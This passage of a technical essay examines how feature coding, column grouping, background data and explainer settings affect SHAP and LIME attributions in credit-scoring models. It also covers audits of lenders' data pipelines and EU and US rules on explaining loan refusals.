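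Education is similar. Suppose one person left school after 12 years and another left university after 15 without a degree. A column for years of schooling separates them, while a column for highest qualification groups them together. Two people with 16 years of schooling, only one of whom graduated, have the same value in the first column but different values in the second. Both columns are plausible raw data, and neither is a one-to-one recoding of the other. Even age in years groups people into one-year bins.

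### Is one column the right unit?

Height and weight, the examples in *LIMEtree*, have clear names and familiar values. But suppose a model's risk score is the body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient who weighs 80 kg and is 1.60 m tall has a score of 31.25. The background is a single person who also weighs 80 kg but is 2.00 m tall, with a score of 20. Since their weights are equal, SHAP attributes the whole difference of 11.25 to height and nothing to weight.

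This is correct for that comparison, but a doctor would more naturally say that the patient weighs too much for their height, which is a statement about both columns together. With a lighter reference person, weight would get some of the credit, but height would keep a positive share as long as the reference person was taller than the patient.

For sugar, the difficulty is choosing how precisely to describe the amount. Sokol and Flach contrast "70 g of sugar per 100 g" with "high sugar content", and suggest that the exact figure may not reflect how people think. To interpret that figure, a reader has to know whether 70 g is a lot. "High" removes that need, but it can cover both 70 g and 95 g, and its meaning depends on who set the boundary. The amount can also be given per spoonful instead of per 100 g. A 15 g spoonful of the same product contains 10.5 g of sugar, which may be more useful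 to someone deciding how much to eat.

Sometimes a column can't be interpreted without knowing which other columns the model has. Lipton notes that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. In an invented example, the numbers of people who get flu are:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
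| Older people | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Younger people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

A model that has age as a feature will learn that vaccinated people have a lower risk than unvaccinated people of the same age, while a model without age will learn that vaccinated people have a higher risk. An attribution to "vaccinated" could therefore be negative for the first model and positive for the second, and each would be faithful to its model. The vaccination column is raw and identical in both tables, so the meaning of its attribution must also depend on which other features the model has.

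Evidence also suggests that people find it hard to use exact numbers. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people predict the output of an app that estimated whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The app used gender, weight, units of alcohol, duration of drinking and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without, and in the second round the researchers directed them to one feature in each case.

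In the second round, accuracy was higher for gender than for weight by 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. People improved between the rounds on gender and stomach fullness, but not on the three numerical features. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of different values matters. The cases included 60 durations and 36 weights, but only two genders. Weight, which *LIMEtree* calls inherently interpretable, was one of the two features people used least accurately. However, the study compared different features, not the same feature in two forms, so it doesn't show that people would do better with weight grouped into bands.

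### Different readers need different features

Zytek and colleagues (2022) group users by what they want to do. Developers and theorists mostly need the features that the model uses. People who use a model to make decisions, and people affected by those decisions, usually need features that describe the world in terms they use themselves. Ethicists may need either, depending on their aims and training.

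The child-welfare screeners relied on age categories such as infant, toddler and teenager, so they found binned age more useful than age in years. These bins follow stages of child development, while bins of equal width may mean nothing to a reader. In online education, broad concepts such as "participation" were more useful than separate counts of videos watched and homework attempted. These are project reports rather than controlled comparisons, but they suggest that no single form of a feature suits every reader.

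*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) defines a representation as interpretable only if a particular person can use it to communicate with the machine. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A familiar name is not enough, because the person may attach a different meaning to it. The machine's features have to align with the person's concepts, which roughly means that nothing other than the concept the person has in mind should change a feature.

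The paper is about features that a network learns, but the same test works for columns. The asthma column fails the test for a reader who thinks only of the disease, because in the hospital's data the column also carries information about treatment. It might pass the test for a doctor who knows how that hospital treats asthma patients. The assumption that raw columns are interpretable is too vague to test unless it specifies a reader.

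### What speaks for raw columns?

Despite these objections, one practical advantage of raw columns is that people can trace them. An applicant can check a recorded income against a payslip, but can't check a composite score without knowing the formula. Security analysts in one of Zytek and colleagues' projects preferred the original network logs to computed features, because they had to investigate the specific web domains in those logs anyway. Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, found some aggregated measurements less interpretable than the original signals. But both groups wanted the record behind the table. If a table contains only a patient's average heart rate, keeping that column raw does not recover the original signal.

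Engineered features can also take effort to learn. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people for experiments with rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens. Some versions of the rules named a combination of conditions and then used the name, while others spelled out the conditions each time. People answered about 8 seconds faster with the spelled-out rules in the meal experiment and 13 seconds faster in the medicine experiment, with no clear difference in accuracy.

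This is a good reason not to invent a "financial resilience index" for a refusal letter. It is a weaker objection to terms readers already know, such as "toddler" or the name of a neighbourhood, because Lage and colleagues chose a task about aliens so that nobody could use prior knowledge.

Another argument for raw columns is that people can act on them, but some engineered features are easy to act on too. An applicant can pay off debt, but can't do much about the third component of a principal component analysis. But Lipton describes credit scores built from bins of features such as debt ratio, and points out that people can improve their ratio by asking for a higher credit limit. Someone who owes $3,000 on a $10,000 limit uses 30% of it. Raising the limit to $15,000 lowers that to 20%, but doesn't make the person better able to repay. A feature that applicants can change is therefore useful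 to them, but not always to the lender.

The law gives a stronger reason to keep some features recognisable. Hwang and colleagues note that basing decisions about individuals on age, gender or race may be illegal. An explanation in terms of anonymous components would not answer a regulator who asks about race. This supports reporting a total for the protected feature, but it does not settle how the lender should code that feature, because the legal concept of race differs from a census column with eight categories.

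Defenders of SHAP can also say that an attribution should change when the input changes, so SHAP made no mistake when binning Ann's age reduced its attribution to zero. This argument supports SHAP's calculation, but it gives no reason to prefer the raw column of years to the age bands, because each attribution is correct for its own input.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Even when a lender keeps every column raw, researchers disagree about what an attribution to a column should mean. As Sarpong and Commey describe the dispute, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional value function confuses association with causation, and they recommend the marginal one for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland favor the conditional one for risk management, arguing that the marginal version's unrealistic rows can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated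 features. People often call marginal attributions "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data", terms that *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses.

Suppose a lender's score is years of schooling divided by 10. The table also has a column for whether the applicant has a degree, which the model ignores. Half of all applicants have a degree and 16 years of schooling, and the rest have no degree and 12 years. The average score is therefore 1.4. For an applicant without a degree, who scores 1.2, the attributions are:

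| | Years of schooling | Degree | Both as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (true to the model) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Conditional (true to the data) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The applicant asks whether not having a degree counted against them, and the answer depends on what they mean. Changing only the degree column would not change the score, so the marginal attribution is right if they are asking about the effect of that change. But the lender could have predicted a low score from the missing degree, and the conditional attribution reflects that. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes from two real applications that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the use.

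That conclusion seems right, but it weakens the case for using raw columns as the units of attribution. In the conditional version, the attribution of schooling depends on whether the table also records degrees. Both columns are raw and easy to understand, yet only the total of their attributions is the same in the two versions. That total would be more useful to an applicant who thinks of education as one thing.

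### Would learned features do better?

Having a neural network learn the features, instead of writing the list by hand, may not avoid the problem. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* explains that training a network to match human labels for its concepts doesn't stop information about one concept from leaking into another, and that the usual accuracy check can miss this. Without labels, a network may learn concepts with no obvious meaning. Sparse autoencoders also learn without labels. They describe a network's internal activity using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Someone still has to choose the length of the list and name the features afterwards, and no attribution method can be independent of every such choice. A loan model retrained on the same table still has a column for income, but a retrained autoencoder starts from new random values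 and may learn a different list. Before giving an applicant a learned feature as the reason for a decision, a lender should at least check that a second training run also finds it.

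## What should be reported with an attribution?

A list of attributions doesn't show the choices behind it. If Ann's lender tells her that age contributed −0.02, she can't know whether it used age in years or in bands, or whom it compared her with. The lender can describe these choices in half a page. Few applicants will want that much detail, so the lender can keep the full description for auditors and send applicants a summary.

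### What belongs in the full record

| What to record | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding of every feature | Age in four bands, each replaced by its median age | Taking a number about bands for one about years |
| Grouping of columns | Three education columns count as one feature | Thinking that a feature matters more, or less, because it has many columns |
| Background data | 1,000 applicants from 2026, drawn at random | Reading a comparison with all applicants as one with approved applicants |
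| Explainer and settings | LIME with its own binning switched off | Comparing numbers that measure different things |
| Noise floor | Age moved by up to 0.01 in ten reruns | Acting on a difference that the next run could reverse |
| Results under two or three other reasonable codings | Age ranks first in years and third in bands | Mistaking an effect of the coding for a fact about the model |

The coding of a feature includes the number for each band, the treatment of missing values and any copies of the column. Patel gave missing answers in the census data their own category, so an attribution can reflect a question the person left blank. Patel also removed a column that repeated education as a number, since keeping both columns would have split the same information between them. A lender that keeps both should report this.

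Hwang and colleagues (2025) illustrate grouping with a medical model that has separate columns for "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". An explanation may list both as important reasons for a non-smoker's low risk of lung cancer, although they are the same reason.

The lender should keep the background rows themselves, with a note on how it chose them. Earlier research cited by Hwang and colleagues found that a lender can lower a protected feature's attribution by choosing rows for that purpose. Summaries of the data can also introduce errors by accident. Patel avoided cluster centres because the table stored occupations as code numbers. Averaging codes 3 and 4 gives 3.5, which the model's one-hot step would turn into a person with no occupation.

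For SHAP, the settings include whether filling-in is marginal or conditional and whether the attributions are in probabilities or on some other scale. By default, KernelSHAP's software may also select some features and give the rest an attribution of exactly zero. If an auditor finds a zero for race, the cause may be this setting rather than the model. Patel switched the setting off.

For LIME, the lender should state whether LIME's own binning was on, which it is unless the user sets `discretize_continuous` to false.

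Recording the random seed may not be enough to reproduce an explanation. Hwang and colleagues (2026) note that when KernelSHAP sampled only some of the groups of features, setting a seed did not control which ones it sampled. Saving the attributions and the software version as well is safer.

To measure the noise floor, the lender reruns the explainer several times, varying everything that would vary in normal use. If the explainer normally draws new background rows for each applicant, it should also draw new ones for each rerun. Running time is a serious obstacle in a large study but hardly one for a single decision. One setup in the 2026 study took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 people once, or roughly 10 seconds each, so five runs for one applicant would take less than a minute. A low noise floor shows only that the explainer is consistent, since, as Patel points out, an explainer that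 always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable.

The other codings, such as the age bands in official statistics, should be justifiable on grounds unrelated to the result. The lender should list them before running the explainer, use the same random seeds for each so that random error doesn't affect the comparison, and report any coding that changes the prediction itself.

### Which uses can tolerate the problem?

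Patel distinguishes readers who want to know which three features mattered most from those who want to know how much each one mattered. For the typical person, the top three would have stayed the same under all six of Patel's binnings. But with the coarsest bins, age's attribution typically moved by about 5% of the total, which Patel considers enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking.

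Even a shortlist needs an estimate of how much the attributions vary between runs, because using different background rows can change the leading feature. A lender can deal with this by listing only the features that rank in the top three in nearly every run and under every coding it tried. If only two features meet that test, listing those two is more useful to an applicant than adding a third that depends on the run.

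Statements about the size of an attribution are much less safe. "Age mattered twice as much as education" compares two numbers, each of which depends on how its feature is coded. Claims that age matters less to one lender than to another, or less than it did last year, have the same problem. Such comparisons need the same coding, grouping, background data and settings on both sides.

The riskiest use of attributions is to conclude that a model ignores a protected feature such as race. A small attribution for race can also come from merged categories, a convenient choice of background data or KernelSHAP's default setting, and these cases are hard to distinguish from a model that ignores race. A marginal attribution that stays large under several codings is much better evidence that the model uses the feature, because the model's output must then change with the feature for at least some rows.

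To test whether a model uses a protected feature directly, an auditor can change that feature in the raw table, run the whole pipeline and count the decisions that change. Changing Ann's age from 30 to 40 turns her refusal into an approval, however the lender groups ages in its explanations. But this test misses other features that stand in for the protected one. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A model could rely on such records even if the table had no column for race.

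### Why does an auditor need the pipeline?

Hwang and colleagues (2025) imagined an audit in which a lender gives the auditor a fixed copy of its prepared data and lets the auditor query the model. The auditor can compute SHAP values for anyone in the data, but the lender has already grouped ages into bands, and the auditor has no raw ages to check the bands against.

The researchers then ran an optimisation program for 300 rounds to find the bands that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible. The explanations still had to match the model's real decisions at least as often as they did with equal-width bands. Age usually ranked lower with the optimised bands than with equal-width ones. On ACS Income, between 89% and 95% of the explanations matched the real decision, depending on the number of bands. The mismatches would be a warning sign, but only to an auditor who also has the model's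 decisions on the raw data.

Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence, but they recommend that audit frameworks cover data engineering decisions as well as the model. In practice, an auditor should ask for the raw table, the code that prepares it for both the model and the explainer, and a way to run altered rows through the whole pipeline. The auditor can then choose other bands and recompute the attributions.

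Finding the same accuracy with a new coding does not assure a lender that its explanations are unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed in Patel's experiment either, and an accuracy test leaves out the made-up rows that SHAP also relies on. A better check after a pipeline change is to recompute the attributions for the same few hundred people and compare the shifts with the noise floor.

### What does the law require?

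Neither the EU rules on explaining decisions nor US guidance on credit refusals specifies how lenders should code features, though one court case came close to doing so. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

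An expert for the Vienna court thought the agency owed the woman it had assessed the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact intervals, or bins, within which different data receive the same value. The Court of Justice did not rule specifically on bins. It held that people subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

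If a credit score uses age bands, the bands are arguably part of the procedure actually applied. Bands that a lender adds only for the explanation are not part of that procedure, so Ann's lender would have trouble defending its second explanation under this wording.

The Court also said that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Ann's lender could tell her that the model would have approved her at 35 with the same degree. That statement doesn't depend on the bands chosen for a SHAP chart, but statements of this kind can depend on what the lender holds fixed. "With a higher income", for example, means something different if debt stays fixed than if the surplus does. A firm that claims trade secrecy, for instance over its pipeline, must still give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may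 see.

*Article 86* of the AI Act also covers cases where a human makes the final decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

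The article's starting date was 2 August 2026, but loan applicants probably can't use it yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Privately run systems already in service by then come under the act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether recoding the features would count as such a change.

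In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The sample forms from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) include a checklist of reasons. In a circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI or complex models not to rely on this checklist if it doesn't accurately and specifically give the actual reasons for a refusal. If a lender's main reason changes when the age bands change, the lender would find it hard to call both reasons accurate.

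The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance, including *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with complex algorithms. Lenders should check whether the 2023 circular is still in effect, for example in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation either way.

The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page also lists an April 2026 rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate). Evidence that a model uses race or age directly may now matter more under the Act, and a misleadingly small attribution would then be more useful to a lender trying to hide that use.

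Colorado will require more disclosure from 1 January 2027. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Ann could then correct a wrong age, but she wouldn't necessarily learn how the bank grouped ages for an explanation.

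### A model report

The settings, seeds and background rows can stay in the full record. For an invented applicant, Eva, the summary might read:

> The bank refused Eva's loan because its model estimated a 62% chance that she would repay, and the bank requires 70%. The average estimate for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from 2026 is 75%. Eva's debt lowered her estimate by 11 points and her temporary job lowered it by 4, while her income raised it by 2. Debt and income are in dollars, and all job columns count as one feature. In ten SHAP runs with new comparison groups, no number changed by more than 1 point. When debt was expressed in bands or as a share of income, it remained the main reason, but income's effect ranged from −1 to +2. Eva would have qualified with $6,000 less debt.
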